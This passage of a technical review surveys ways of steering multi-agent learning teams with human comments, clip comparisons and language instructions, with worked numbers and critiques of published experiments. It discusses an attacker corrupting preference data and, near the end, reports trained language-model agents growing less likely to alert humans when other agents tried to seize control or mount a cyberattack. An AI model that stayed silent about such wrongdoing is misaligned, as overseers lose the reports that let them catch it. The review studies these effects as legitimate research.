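The full method also did better than the standard algorithms in two other kitchens, with a simpler recipe, and in simulated five-a-side football. In the football test, people watched a 60-second clip of the opening attack and gave advice such as "agents should run into space". Wang and colleagues do not say who gave the comments or how many people took part.

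They also tried replacing the person with a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received one video frame per second. It gave vague advice such as "improve coordination", whereas the person pointed out that the cooks had used the wrong vegetable and had to chop and mix before serving. The model's comments helped little. Since Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, this is weak evidence about what current models could do.

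### How well does M3HF withstand bad comments?

Wang and colleagues claim that their method is robust to poor comments. In their test, the commenter told the cooks after every round that they had made two salads successfully and had nothing to improve, although they were coordinating badly. The team performed only slightly worse than agents trained by independent learning without comments. However, the false comment did not ask the cooks to do anything. An instruction such as "everyone wait by the hatch" would be a harder test, because the language model could turn it into a reward for doing the wrong thing.

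They also offer a proof that the final return on the original reward is at least the starting return plus the gains from all the helpful comments, minus one bounded loss, no matter how many bad comments there were. They argue that the program reduces a bad comment's weight before losses can accumulate. But the program adjusts only the newest term, so the onion term in the example would fall once, from 0.36 to 0.26, and then shrink only through the ordinary decay.

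The bound on the loss is also too large to be useful. It contains the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 for the γ of 0.99 in the experiments. With a maximum reward of 200 and a decay factor of 0.9, the bound allows a loss of up to 200 × 200 × 1/4 = 10,000 points from one bad comment after one good comment, while a perfect episode earns less than 230. The proof also assumes that training always finds a nearly optimal policy for the current reward, which several independent learners may not do.

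The weight adjustment has its own credit assignment problem. All three cooks share the original reward, so if the return rises, every cook's newest term gains weight, even if only one of the comments helped. The return may also have risen simply because the cooks practiced for another 5,000 episodes.

A more basic limit is that the program evaluates every comment by the original reward. Suppose a person tells the cooks not to carry knives through the corridor while someone else is in it. The comment is sensible, but following it slows deliveries, so the return falls and the program reduces the comment's weight. Although the method can protect a well-specified task from bad comments, it therefore cannot use good comments to repair a badly specified one, which is often why a person is asked to comment.

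### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A comparison asks less of the person than a comment, because they need not work out what went wrong. The usual way to turn comparisons into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards of two clips, the probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))].

If the clips have equal returns, the probability that the person chooses clip A is 50%. If A's return is higher by 2, it is 88%, and if A's is higher by 4, it is 98%. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward for each step, adds up the rewards over each clip to get its return, and adjusts the guesses until the person's actual choices are as likely as possible under the formula.

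In a team, many ways of dividing reward among the agents fit the same human choices. Suppose people prefer clip A to clip B 88% of the time, so the three cooks' combined reward must be 2 points higher in A. The algorithm could give all 2 points to the cook who carried the plate, or it could give 3 to that cook, 1 to the one who chopped and −2 to the third, who blocked the corridor. Both divisions predict the same choices, so repeating the comparison would not show which is right. Comparing two clips in which only the third cook behaves differently would help, because any preference must then be due to that cook's behaviour.

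The same ambiguity exists over time, since the 2 points could belong to any step of the clip. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the fitted reward tends to be concentrated in a few steps, which makes it hard to learn from. Adding a penalty for sudden changes in reward between neighbouring steps improved results in two of the four test environments, but not in Overcooked or a game of tag.

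### Why the clips must show agents deviating alone

Zhang and colleagues assume that every pair of clips comes with a separate preference label for each agent, so they don't have to divide credit among the agents. With three cooks, a person would have to answer three questions about each pair.

Their main theoretical question is which clips the data must include if the algorithm is to find a Nash equilibrium from recorded comparisons alone. With one agent, it is enough for the clips to cover the best policy well, because a cautious algorithm can stay away from anything the clips do not show. With several agents, this is no longer enough. They prove it with two games in which one player tries to make a payoff large and the other tries to make it small:

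| Choices | In the clips? | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose option 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both choose option 2 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximiser chooses 1, minimiser chooses 2 | No | 1 | 0 |
| Maximiser chooses 2, minimiser chooses 1 | No | 0 | 1 |

In game 1, the equilibrium is for both players to choose option 1, since either would do worse by switching alone. In game 2, it is for both to choose option 2. The clips include the equilibrium of each game, but the recorded payoffs are all 0.5, so every comparison in both games is equally likely to go either way. No algorithm can distinguish the games from these data, so any answer will be wrong by a wide margin in at least one of them.

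The missing information is what happens when one player deviates alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium can be found if the data cover both the equilibrium and every such deviation. This is far less than covering every joint action. With three cooks who have five actions each, only 12 of the 124 alternatives to a given joint action in any one state are lone deviations. With ten cooks, only 40 of nearly ten million are. The data must also cover the situations that a deviation leads to, much as Tang and colleagues found for demonstrations. The algorithm in the proof is too slow to use.

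Their experiments therefore use a simpler algorithm. The researchers recorded clips of expert, novice and random agents, and of teams of experts with one weaker member. A program, rather than people, generated the preferences between clips from their true returns, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The table gives the results for two-cook Overcooked and for a game in which each of two agents must reach a landmark that only its partner can identify. Higher numbers are better in both.

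| Source of the clips | Overcooked | Landmark game |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 3.4 ± 7.2 | −29.0 ± 2.9 |
| 3/4 experts, 1/4 random | 35.3 ± 55.2 | −18.8 ± 0.4 |
| 1/2 experts, 1/4 experts with one weaker member, 1/4 random | 221.8 ± 26.7 | −18.8 ± 0.6 |
| Equal parts experts, experts with one weaker member, novices, random | 238.9 ± 3.5 | −18.9 ± 0.6 |

As the theory predicts, replacing a quarter of the clips in Overcooked with ones in which one cook was weaker raised the return from 35 to 222. Random clips were enough in the landmark game, and the choice of clips made almost no difference in a third game, where agents spread out to cover landmarks. Using only clips of experts worked badly in the first two games, perhaps because two good performances differ too little for a comparison to be very informative.

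Besides the learned reward, the agents needed a bonus for staying close to the recorded behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues removed the bonus in Overcooked, the return fell from 238.9 to 0, even with the most varied clips. An offline learner cannot try an action to see what happens, so without the bonus it drifts towards actions whose rewards it has badly overestimated.

### Learning from comparisons without a separate reward model

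Learning a reward first and a policy second lets errors build up, since the policy will exploit any mistake in the reward. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, combine the two stages. They start from the relation between an action's long-term value Q, its immediate reward r and the value V of the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′).

Rearranging this gives r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), so every set of values implies a reward. If chopping has a value of 10, the next state has a value of 9 and γ is 0.95, the implied reward for chopping is 10 − 0.95 × 9 = 1.45. The algorithm puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the values directly until they fit the comparisons. V is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values, so it doesn't need to be estimated separately.

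The person compares only the team's clips, and the algorithm has to divide the credit. Each agent has its own value estimate, and the team's value is a weighted sum of them. The weights are learned and cannot be negative. To obtain the policies, each agent then imitates its own recorded actions, but an action counts for more if the team's joint action at that moment was better than usual:

weight = exp[(Q_team − V_team)/β].

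With β = 1, a joint action 1 point better than the state's value gets 2.7 times the weight of an average one, and a joint action 1 point worse gets 0.37 times. Every agent gets the same weight at each step. If the third cook stood in the corridor during an otherwise excellent step, it learns to copy that too, unless the team did better in other clips when it stood elsewhere, so varied clips are important here too.

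Bui and colleagues tested the method on 19 StarCraft tasks, with 2,000 comparisons for each. They state that no human-labelled preference datasets exist for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they made their own labels in two ways. In the first, they marked whichever clip came from the better set of recordings as preferred. In the second, they gave GPT-4o details such as the units' remaining health and had it choose between the clips.

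With the rule's labels, O-MAPL won more often than the two-stage method on all 19 tasks, by about 11 percentage points on average. Most of this gain came from skipping the reward model. A version that added up the agents' values without learned weights was less than 3 points behind O-MAPL on average and did as well or better on three tasks.

O-MAPL also did better with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule's on 18 of the 19 tasks. This may be due more to the rule's weakness than to GPT-4o's skill. The rule prefers a clip from the better recordings even if the units played that battle badly, while GPT-4o had information about how the battle went. Both kinds of labels were meant to favor winning, which the game already measures. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can recover a known goal, but not whether they can capture one that exists only in a person's mind.

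Making this many comparisons would also be a burden for real people. If watching and judging a pair takes 30 seconds, 2,000 pairs take almost 17 hours for a single map. Bui and colleagues list this need for data as a limitation of the method.

### When some of the preferences are corrupted

The Bradley-Terry model accounts for people sometimes choosing the worse clip at random, but not for someone tampering with the data. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study an attacker who can inspect all the data and change a fraction ε of it, both clips and labels. As in Zhang and colleagues' work, each agent has its own label.

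Their algorithms estimate each agent's reward with a method that limits the influence of samples that fit badly. They then look for a policy from which the agents have little to gain by deviating, even if the estimated rewards are somewhat wrong. The measure of success is the Nash gap, which adds up how much each agent could gain by changing its own policy alone. The paper proves three results:

- If the data cover all relevant behaviour, the Nash gap grows almost in proportion to ε. Cutting the corrupted share from 4% to 1% makes this part of the bound about four times smaller.
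- If the data cover only an equilibrium and the lone deviations from it, the gap grows with √ε. The same cut only halves it.
- Finding these policies is not computationally feasible in general. A faster algorithm achieves the √ε rate for a weaker form of correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations.

All three bounds also grow with the number of agents. With more data, they shrink towards the part caused by corruption. The full bound in the first result contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the game. That factor is about 485 million for a 20-step game, so the result describes how the gap changes with ε rather than how large it will be.

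These results involve no human preferences and assume that clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They also don't cover a bias that everyone shares. If everyone who compares clips prefers the cook who looks busy, none of their labels counts as corrupted, and the algorithm will learn to reward looking busy.

### Rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged

M3HF's onion term shows how an added reward can distort a task. Agent 1 loses points at every step it spends away from the onion, even if it has left the onion with a teammate and gone to fetch a plate. Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding changes in position instead of the position itself. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

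F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from state s to s′. For the onion, Φ could be the negative distance to it.

Suppose agent 1 is five squares from the onion and γ is 0.95. If it walks one square towards the onion and back, the added rewards are 1.2 and −0.75, which total 0.49 after discounting. If it stands still for two steps, it gets 0.25 twice, which also totals 0.49 after discounting. The detour therefore earns nothing extra, whereas under the plain distance term the detour would earn 1 point more than standing still.

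This is because the potential of every state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted added rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero in every final state, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which no agent can influence.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that the same holds for several agents, each with its own potential. The shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original, a result Devlin and Kudenko had already proved in 2011. Lu and colleagues also show that for any other form of added reward based on state changes, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibria. The requirement that the potential be zero at the end is easy to overlook. If a program stops every episode after 200 steps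 but leaves the potential at its usual value, a cook gains by being near the onion when time runs out.

The potential must also depend only on the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of rewarding one agent when another does well. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players might get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player then does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If each instead receives the sum of both rewards, cooperating gives 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator, and 5 rather than 2 against a defector. Mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, so the added reward has changed the game, possibly in the way the designer wants.

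The potential does not have to be written by hand. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a vision-based potential and argues that the equilibria stay the same whether all or only some of the agents receive the shaping reward.

A person can still influence a team through a potential. Keeping left and keeping right in the corridor both remain equilibria, but a potential that favours the left side during training may lead the cooks to settle there, and it can also speed up learning. It cannot make the cooks give up an equilibrium for behaviour that the original reward punishes. If someone asks them to keep knives out of a crowded corridor, even though this slows deliveries, a potential will not make that request worth following. The designer has to change the reward in a way that changes the game, which loses the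 guarantee that the equilibria stay the same.

*ARMS* (2026) proves that in a game without randomness, a new reward also preserves the Nash equilibria if, whatever the other agents' policies, it ranks each agent's possible runs in the same order as the original reward. Because this condition depends only on order, a reward learned from comparisons could have the wrong size everywhere and still preserve the equilibria, as long as it ranked every run correctly.

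When outcomes are random, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. Suppose a cook can take a safe route worth 3 points or a risky one worth 10 or 0 with equal chance. The risky route is better, averaging 5 points. If the learned reward gives the good outcome 5 points instead of 10, the order of the three outcomes is unchanged, but the risky route now averages 2.5, so the cook takes the safe one.

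## How do natural-language instructions steer a team?

An instruction such as "keep the corridor clear" can influence a team without first becoming a reward. Each policy can take the instruction as input, alongside the positions of the cooks and plates. It can then respond to a new instruction immediately, if training has prepared it for that kind of sentence. Alternatively, a language model can judge which actions fit the instruction, and training can pull the policies towards those actions. The trained agents then follow that one instruction and need retraining for another. Both methods differ from the forest-fire experiments, where words led to overrides, and from M3HF, where they led to new reward terms.

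### Instructors and executors in a strategy game

In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019), pairs of people ran an army together in a simple real-time strategy game against a hand-written program. The instructor wrote instructions but could not control the units. The executor controlled the units with a mouse, and their job was to carry out the instructions rather than to win. Both saw the same part of the map.

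The pairs played 5,392 games and produced 76,045 instructions, two-thirds of them unique. An average game lasted 16 minutes and contained 14 instructions, each of which led to roughly seven actions by the units. Some instructions were simple orders to build or attack, while others contained conditions or exceptions, such as "If attacked retreat south" and "Send all but 1 peasant to mine".

The researchers then trained two neural networks to imitate the two roles. The instructor network chose from the 500 most common instructions. The executor network took the game state and the five latest instructions as input, then picked an action for every unit. It needed several instructions because an order to keep scouting still applies to the scout after newer orders have gone to other units. For each unit, the network learned how much weight to give each instruction, based partly on its age. Its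 win rate fell from 57.9% to 52.9% when it received only the newest instruction.

All the networks played against one that had copied the human executors' actions without reading any instructions:

| How the executor network read instructions | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| Each instruction as a separate label | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| As a set of words, ignoring their order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
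| As words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

A network that processes the individual words of an instruction can apply what it learned from "build 2 dragons" to "build 3 dragons", unlike one that treats every instruction as a separate label. The network must also account for word order, since "attack the dragon with the archer" and "attack the archer with the dragon" contain the same words but mean different things.

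The instructor network, not a live person, gave the instructions in these matches, and it sometimes ordered attacks with units the army did not have. The executor network sometimes acted without any instruction, partly because some of the people it imitated had done so. It also controlled the whole army alone, and neither network learned by trial and error. The experiment shows that language is a useful way to pass plans to many units, but it does not show what happens when each unit is a separate learner.

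### Pulling a policy towards a sentence

When agents learn separately, an instruction can settle which convention they adopt. Hu and Sadigh (2023) illustrate this in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* with a game for two agents, Alice and Bob. The game has five numbered balls, some worth +1 point and the others −1. Alice sees the values and says a number. Bob, who can't see the values, either picks up a ball or ends the game. Once he picks up a ball, its value becomes −1.

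People would expect Bob to take the ball whose number Alice says. But a code in which "one" means ball 3 and "two" means ball 5 earns just as much once both agents have learned it, and ordinary reinforcement learning may settle on any such code. Hu and Sadigh's method, instructRL, uses a sentence to choose among them:

1. A person writes an instruction before training, such as "I should select the same number as my partner".
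2. During training, a program describes the agent's situation and its possible actions in words.
3. A language model scores each action, given the instruction and the description.
4. The program converts the scores into probabilities, p(a), that add up to 1.
5. The agent learns by reinforcement but chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + λ log p(a).

Q is the agent's estimate of long-term reward, as before, and λ sets how strongly the instruction counts. Suppose one action has a value of 1.0 and a score of 0.1, while another has a value of 0.9 and a score of 0.9. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 1.0 − 0.23 = 0.77 and 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89, so the agent takes the second action. With λ = 0.02, they are 0.95 and 0.90, so it takes the first. The choice switches at a λ of about 0.046. If two actions have equal values, even a tiny positive λ makes the agent take the one with the higher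 score.

The agent also uses this sum when it updates its estimates. It finds the next action with the highest sum, then moves Q(s, a) towards the reward received plus γ times that action's Q-value. The log term affects which action is chosen but isn't included in the value, so Q still estimates points in the game. An added reward would change what Q estimates.

A second version, for PPO, subtracts λ KL(π‖p) from the objective. This is the same penalty as in human-regularised learning, except that p comes from the language model's probabilities instead of recorded human play.

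In the ball game, Hu and Sadigh used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and gave the instruction only to Bob. Alice learned by ordinary Q-learning. In all ten training runs, the pair settled on the natural code. They also learned that Alice should repeat a number when no good balls remain and that Bob should then stop, although the instruction did not mention stopping and GPT-J could not work it out. Without the instruction, the agents scored just as well but used codes that a person would struggle to guess.

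### Two conventions for Hanabi

In Hanabi, each hint names a colour or a rank, and it may mean "play this card" or "keep this card for later". Experienced players often use colour hints to mean "play" and rank hints to mean "keep", but the reverse works equally well.

Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each convention. The colour instruction was for the agent to play the cards whose colour its partner had just named, and otherwise to consider giving a colour hint. GPT-3.5 then answered yes or no to questions such as whether to play a particular card after a particular move by the partner. The prompts left out the rules of Hanabi and the rest of the game state. There were only 3,852 such questions, so the program could collect all the answers before training began.

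The instruction needed very little weight. In the Q-learning version, a "yes" was worth λ more than a "no". The researchers started λ at 0.15 points and halved it every 50,000 updates, so it was below 0.01 by the end, in a game where each card played earns one point. Out of 25 points, the agents averaged 23.8 with the colour instruction and 23.9 with the rank instruction, compared with 24.0 without an instruction. The instructed agents relied mostly on the kind of hint their instruction named. Agents from different training runs could also play together with almost no loss of points.

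These agents began as copies of an agent that used both kinds of hint equally and played only cards it knew to be safe, rather than learning Hanabi from scratch. That is an easy starting point for an instruction, since neither convention was established yet. The instruction might need a much stronger influence to change an agent already committed to the opposite convention.

### What people gained from knowing the instruction

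Ten people then each played three games in random order: one with an ordinary Q-learning agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. A team that makes three wrong plays loses and scores zero.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning agent | 9.8 ± 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
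| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 ± 3.2 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

The gain came almost entirely from losing fewer games. In the games that teams completed, the averages were about 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8.

People did better with the instruction-trained agents than with the ordinary agent only if they had read the instruction, which told them the convention. No group read a description of the ordinary agent's habits, so we can't tell how much of the gain depended on instructRL. It probably helped by producing agents whose habits can be described in a sentence or two, whereas the ordinary agent used a mixture of hints that would take longer to explain.

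The researchers chose both instructions, and the participants adapted to them without telling an agent how they preferred to play.

The instruction stays fixed throughout training, so following a new one takes another 250,000 updates, each using 128 games. Hu and Sadigh tried to avoid this retraining by adding λ log p to the values of a finished agent. The agent's score rose only from 21.1 to 21.3 with a partner that used the rank convention, and from 21.9 to 22.0 with one that used the colour convention. Its score with copies of itself fell steadily as λ increased. The change affected the agent's choices, but its values were still based on a partner with its old habits, so it adopted only part of the convention.

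### A separate sentence for each robot

Morad, Blumenkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation*, trained policies that accept new instructions while the robots are running. Each wheeled robot receives its own sentence, such as "Agent, navigate to the left edge". A language model converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The policies take every robot's embedding, position and velocity as input and choose one of eight directions or no movement for each robot. The language model runs only once per sentence, so choosing an action takes under 2 milliseconds.

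The training data came from a single robot that moved at random for 90 minutes. To imitate a team of five, a program picked five moments from the recording and treated them as five robots acting at the same time, each with a randomly chosen instruction. It calculated whether they would have collided, and rewarded each robot for approaching its goal without a collision. This works because the robots affect one another only by getting in the way. The method would fail in the kitchen, because a recording of one cook doesn't show another cook accepting a plate.

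As in other offline learning, overestimated actions are a problem. Suppose nine next actions are each worth 5 points, but the agent wrongly values one of them at 8. Ordinary Q-learning takes the highest estimate, 8, and passes the error back to earlier actions. Morad and colleagues instead used the average of the nine, which is 5.3, or a weighted average that favours the better actions. On the real robots, ordinary Q-learning sent them to the edge of the arena and left them there whatever the instruction was. The two averaging rules worked much better:

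| Team and learning rule | Familiar instructions solved | Unseen instructions solved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 robots, plain average | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 robots, weighted average | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 5 robots, weighted average | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The robots had no collisions in 40 minutes of tests with three robots, and two light scrapes in 20 minutes with five. The researchers counted a set of instructions as solved if the robots' average distance from their goals fell below 25 centimetres. This average could hide one robot's failure, because four robots 5 centimetres from their goals and a fifth a metre away would average 24 centimetres.

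In simulation, 22 minutes of the recording gave nearly the same results as all 90. The paper's claim that "as little as 20 minutes" of data is enough comes from those simulated tests.

The researchers built their instructions from a dozen sentence patterns, such as "head towards the" and "proceed to the", and 37 names for four edges and four corners. They trained on 396 instructions and held back eight as the "unseen" ones. The results show that the robots could understand a new wording for a familiar kind of place, but not that they could follow "stay behind the red robot" or "go to the middle".

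### One sentence for the whole team

Instructing every robot separately avoids confusion about who should do what, but it takes a lot of the person's attention. In the five-robot tests, each robot got a new instruction from the prepared list every 30 seconds. A person giving these instructions live would have to produce one every six seconds on average.

Yano, Shibata and colleagues (2025), in *ICCO*, therefore let the person address the whole team. Three simulated robots collect resources in a 6.5-metre square and intercept an invader before it reaches their base. Each sees only what lies within 65 centimetres. An instruction reaches them in four stages:

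1. The person gives one instruction, such as "Go Right".
2. GPT-4o converts it into a series of waypoints for each robot. Its prompt orders it to comply strictly and leaves out the team's task.
3. The coordinator, a learned policy that sees the whole field, combines the waypoints with the positions of the robots, resources and invader. It sends each robot a short list of numbers as guidance.
4. Each robot chooses its action from that guidance and its own narrow view.

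The coordinator and the robots train together, without the language model. A program supplies random waypoints in place of instructions, which saves computing time and means the policies never have to learn English. The reward is the sum of points for the task and points for following the waypoints. Another training term raises the coordinator's score when a second network can reconstruct its messages from what the robots do afterwards, which encourages messages that visibly affect the robots' behavior.

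Yano and colleagues compared ICCO with QMIX, a standard method that trains the agents' values together. In one version of QMIX, each robot received the instruction and its own observations, and in another it could also see the whole field. The researchers first ran 20 trials with waypoints that sent the robots through the four quarters of the field. The QMIX robots went to the right quarter but failed to bring resources home or stop the invader. The ICCO robots stayed roughly in the right quarter while doing both jobs, and earned the highest total reward. When ICCO was trained without the extra training term, its robots also largely failed at both jobs.

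The researchers then tried the instruction "Go right" on four-legged robots, using motion-capture cameras to track each robot's position. They write that the robots behaved much as they had in simulation, but give no figures for this demonstration. The researchers themselves wrote the few instructions they tested.

### When the instruction conflicts with the task

Of the four spoken-style instructions in the ICCO experiments, only "Gather Center" suited the task, because the invader heads for the centre. With that instruction, ICCO's robots stayed closer together than QMIX's, collected more resources and stopped more invaders. The other three instructions were to form a line on the right, form a line at the top, and spread out. The QMIX robots obeyed these and largely neglected the task, while ICCO's robots still stopped invaders but collected fewer resources.

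How far a robot departs from an instruction depends on the reward weights that the designer chose. Moving exactly in the direction of the waypoints earns up to 1.3 points per step, and picking up a resource earns 5. Suppose the instruction is to go right and a resource lies two steps to the left. Going right for four steps earns 5.2 points. Fetching the resource and returning earns −2.6 for the two steps in the wrong direction, 2.6 for the two steps back and 5 for the pick-up, or 5 in total, with another point if the robot later takes the resource home. The two choices are almost equal. If the resource is three steps away, obeying earns 7.8 points and the robot should ignore it. (This leaves out a small term for distance from the waypoint.)

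The person giving the instruction does not see or control this exchange rate. An operator who says "Go Right" as a suggestion and one who says it because the left side is unsafe would get the same behaviour. Yano and colleagues also report total reward, which combines compliance and task return, and show compliance separately only through the robots' paths. A higher total therefore doesn't establish that the team followed its instructions more closely.

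They also tested whether a better prompt could replace the coordinator. They told GPT-4o about the resources, the invader and the rewards, then let QMIX robots follow its waypoints. These are the average counts over 20 trials:

| System | Resources picked up | Resources delivered | Invaders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCO | 5.6 ± 2.2 | 3.7 ± 1.8 | 10.5 ± 2.9 |
| Prompted GPT-4o, robots also trained on the task reward | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 3.0 ± 1.6 | 6.8 ± 3.2 |
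| Prompted GPT-4o, robots trained only to follow waypoints | 3.0 ± 1.1 | 1.1 ± 0.7 | 2.0 ± 1.7 |

Yano and colleagues conclude that a prompted language model cannot replace the coordinator, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. ICCO's lead over the better of the prompted systems is clear only for stopping invaders, and GPT-4o planned from the starting positions, while the coordinator could respond to the invader's movements. A current model that received regular position updates would be a fairer comparison.

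### Instructions that do not name an agent

Suppose a person tells three identical cooks, "one of you fetch a plate", and each decides alone whether to go. If each goes with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one goes is 3*p*(1 − *p*)², which peaks at only 44% when *p* is 1/3. At that value, nobody goes in 30% of cases, and at least two go in the remaining 26%. Better understanding of English would not help, because the instruction does not specify which cook should go. The cooks need another way to choose, such as a rule that the nearest one goes, and they must be able to see who is nearest.

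The systems described so far resolve this ambiguity in different ways. Morad and colleagues require the person to address each robot. In the strategy game, one network decides for all the units, so it can choose a single scout. In ICCO, GPT-4o assigns waypoints, and the coordinator, which sees the whole field, can adjust them. Both the strategy game and ICCO therefore rely on a central component, but the robots then depend on receiving its messages.

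Instructions can be ambiguous even for a single agent. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *DAIL* that the flexibility of language creates ambiguity between tasks, which severely degrades the performance of policies that follow instructions. Their method estimates the distribution of an action's possible returns, not just the average, which makes tasks easier to tell apart. It also trains the agent to match instructions with the behaviour they describe.

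Several instructions may be in force at once. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) gives a single agent a list of tips that apply at different stages of a task. One policy picks the most relevant tip every few steps, and another chooses actions with that tip in mind. On a benchmark that requires the agent to use written guidance, this did better than reading all the tips together. For a team, the first policy would have to pick a tip for each agent, and tips that make sense individually might still send two cooks into the same corridor at once.

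### Instructions that training did not cover

A policy can follow only instructions that its designers gave it a way to represent. ICCO represents every instruction as waypoints, so it can express "Go Right" but not "don't touch the resources until the invader has gone." Yano and colleagues say that moving beyond tasks on a flat field will require better ways of turning language into numbers. InstructRL needs a description of every action in words, which is easy to write for "play my card at position A" but not for the joint angles of a robot arm.

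The choice of language model can also limit the range of instructions a team can follow. Before training their robots, Morad and colleagues checked whether a small network could recover a goal's coordinates from the embedding of an unseen instruction. The average error was 7 centimetres with the model they eventually used and nearly a metre with another, in an area less than four metres across. The second model's embeddings did not separate the places well enough for the robots to tell them apart.

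Recording how people talk to their teammates would widen the range of language, but it is expensive. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead proposes generating synthetic messages, training a network to encode them, and then training a teammate's policy on the encoded messages. This keeps the policy small and fast while training it to respond to ordinary sentences. How well it works with real speakers will depend on how closely the synthetic messages resemble what people say.

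### When the language model misreads the instruction

In the Hanabi experiments, GPT-3.5 answered every question correctly when the instructions put key words in quotation marks. Without the quotation marks, it made one mistake in 3,852 questions for each instruction. A shorter instruction that ended with "Otherwise, I should hint color to my partner" caused 113 mistakes, nearly all after the partner had given a rank hint. GPT-3.5 approved of playing a card whose rank the partner had just named, although under the colour convention that card might be one to keep.

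These mistakes had little effect. When agents trained with the shorter instructions played with agents trained on the longer ones, they scored only 0.05 to 0.06 points less than pairs that shared the longer instruction. When Hu and Sadigh flipped answers at random, the agents tolerated errors in 10 to 15% of the answers. Reinforcement learning can correct such errors because following bad advice lowers the score.

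But the reward cannot correct an error that does not lower it. If a language model confuses left and right and the instruction is to keep left in the corridor, the cooks will learn to keep right, pass each other smoothly and earn full reward. Instructions matter most when the options earn equal reward, which is also when the reward cannot reveal the language model's mistakes. The designer has to check for them directly, as Hu and Sadigh did by comparing GPT-3.5's answers with a hand-written rule and counting which hints the agents used.

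### Teams of language-model agents

Agents that are language models can read an instruction without a separate translator. Until recently, designers prompted the models in most such teams but did not train them together. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes newer work that trains the team with multi-agent reinforcement learning. In MAPoRL, several models answer a question separately and then discuss it, and all of them learn from a shared score for the answers and discussion. CollabUIAgents uses a language model to divide credit among agents that operate apps and websites. Its 7-billion-parameter team reportedly adapted to new environments better than a much larger model that was only prompted.

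Agents can be trained without changing a model's parameters. In *LangMARL* (2026), each agent's policy is a text of instructions, rules or examples, and a language model chooses the agent's actions based on this text and a description of the situation. A person could in principle steer such an agent by editing its text.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained the largest team of this kind, Avalon-M1-Mini, on 147 task environments. The team has up to nine agents, which run on copies of the same 120-billion-parameter model. One agent, the CEO, receives the task prompt, decides how many specialists to create and writes each one's role description. The agents then share files and post messages in channels, under a time limit that makes working in parallel worthwhile. A person using such a system would only have to instruct the CEO, but the specialists would receive their roles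 in the CEO's words rather than the person's.

Every agent learns from the same team reward, with no attempt to work out who earned it. An agent can therefore be rewarded for a success it hindered, like the cook who blocks the corridor and still gets credit for the salad. With enough varied runs, though, unhelpful behaviour should turn up more often in failures than in successes. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Two other language models did worse as teams than alone on 12 of the 16, which suggests that working as a team can hurt performance without suitable training.

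The gain from teamwork itself was modest. The full team of nine beat a single copy of the trained model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. The largest reported gain was on difficult mathematical proofs, from 23.8% to 39.0%, while coding did not improve. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent produce as much text as the whole team, it achieved about four-fifths of the gain. The team's main advantage was speed, as they estimated that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

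The reward depended on the outcomes of tasks from prepared environments, so an instruction could shape the team's behaviour only as far as following it affected those outcomes. Zarov and colleagues tested what happened to behaviour that the reward did not cover, using three scenarios in which agents could take part in wrongdoing or report it to people. The agents almost always refused to take part throughout training, but they became less likely to alert a human when other agents tried to seize control or carry out a cyberattack. In the third scenario, which involved a doctored safety report, alerts fell and then recovered. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside the team, but they have not yet tested this by adding such a reward.

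## Can guiding one agent steer the whole team?

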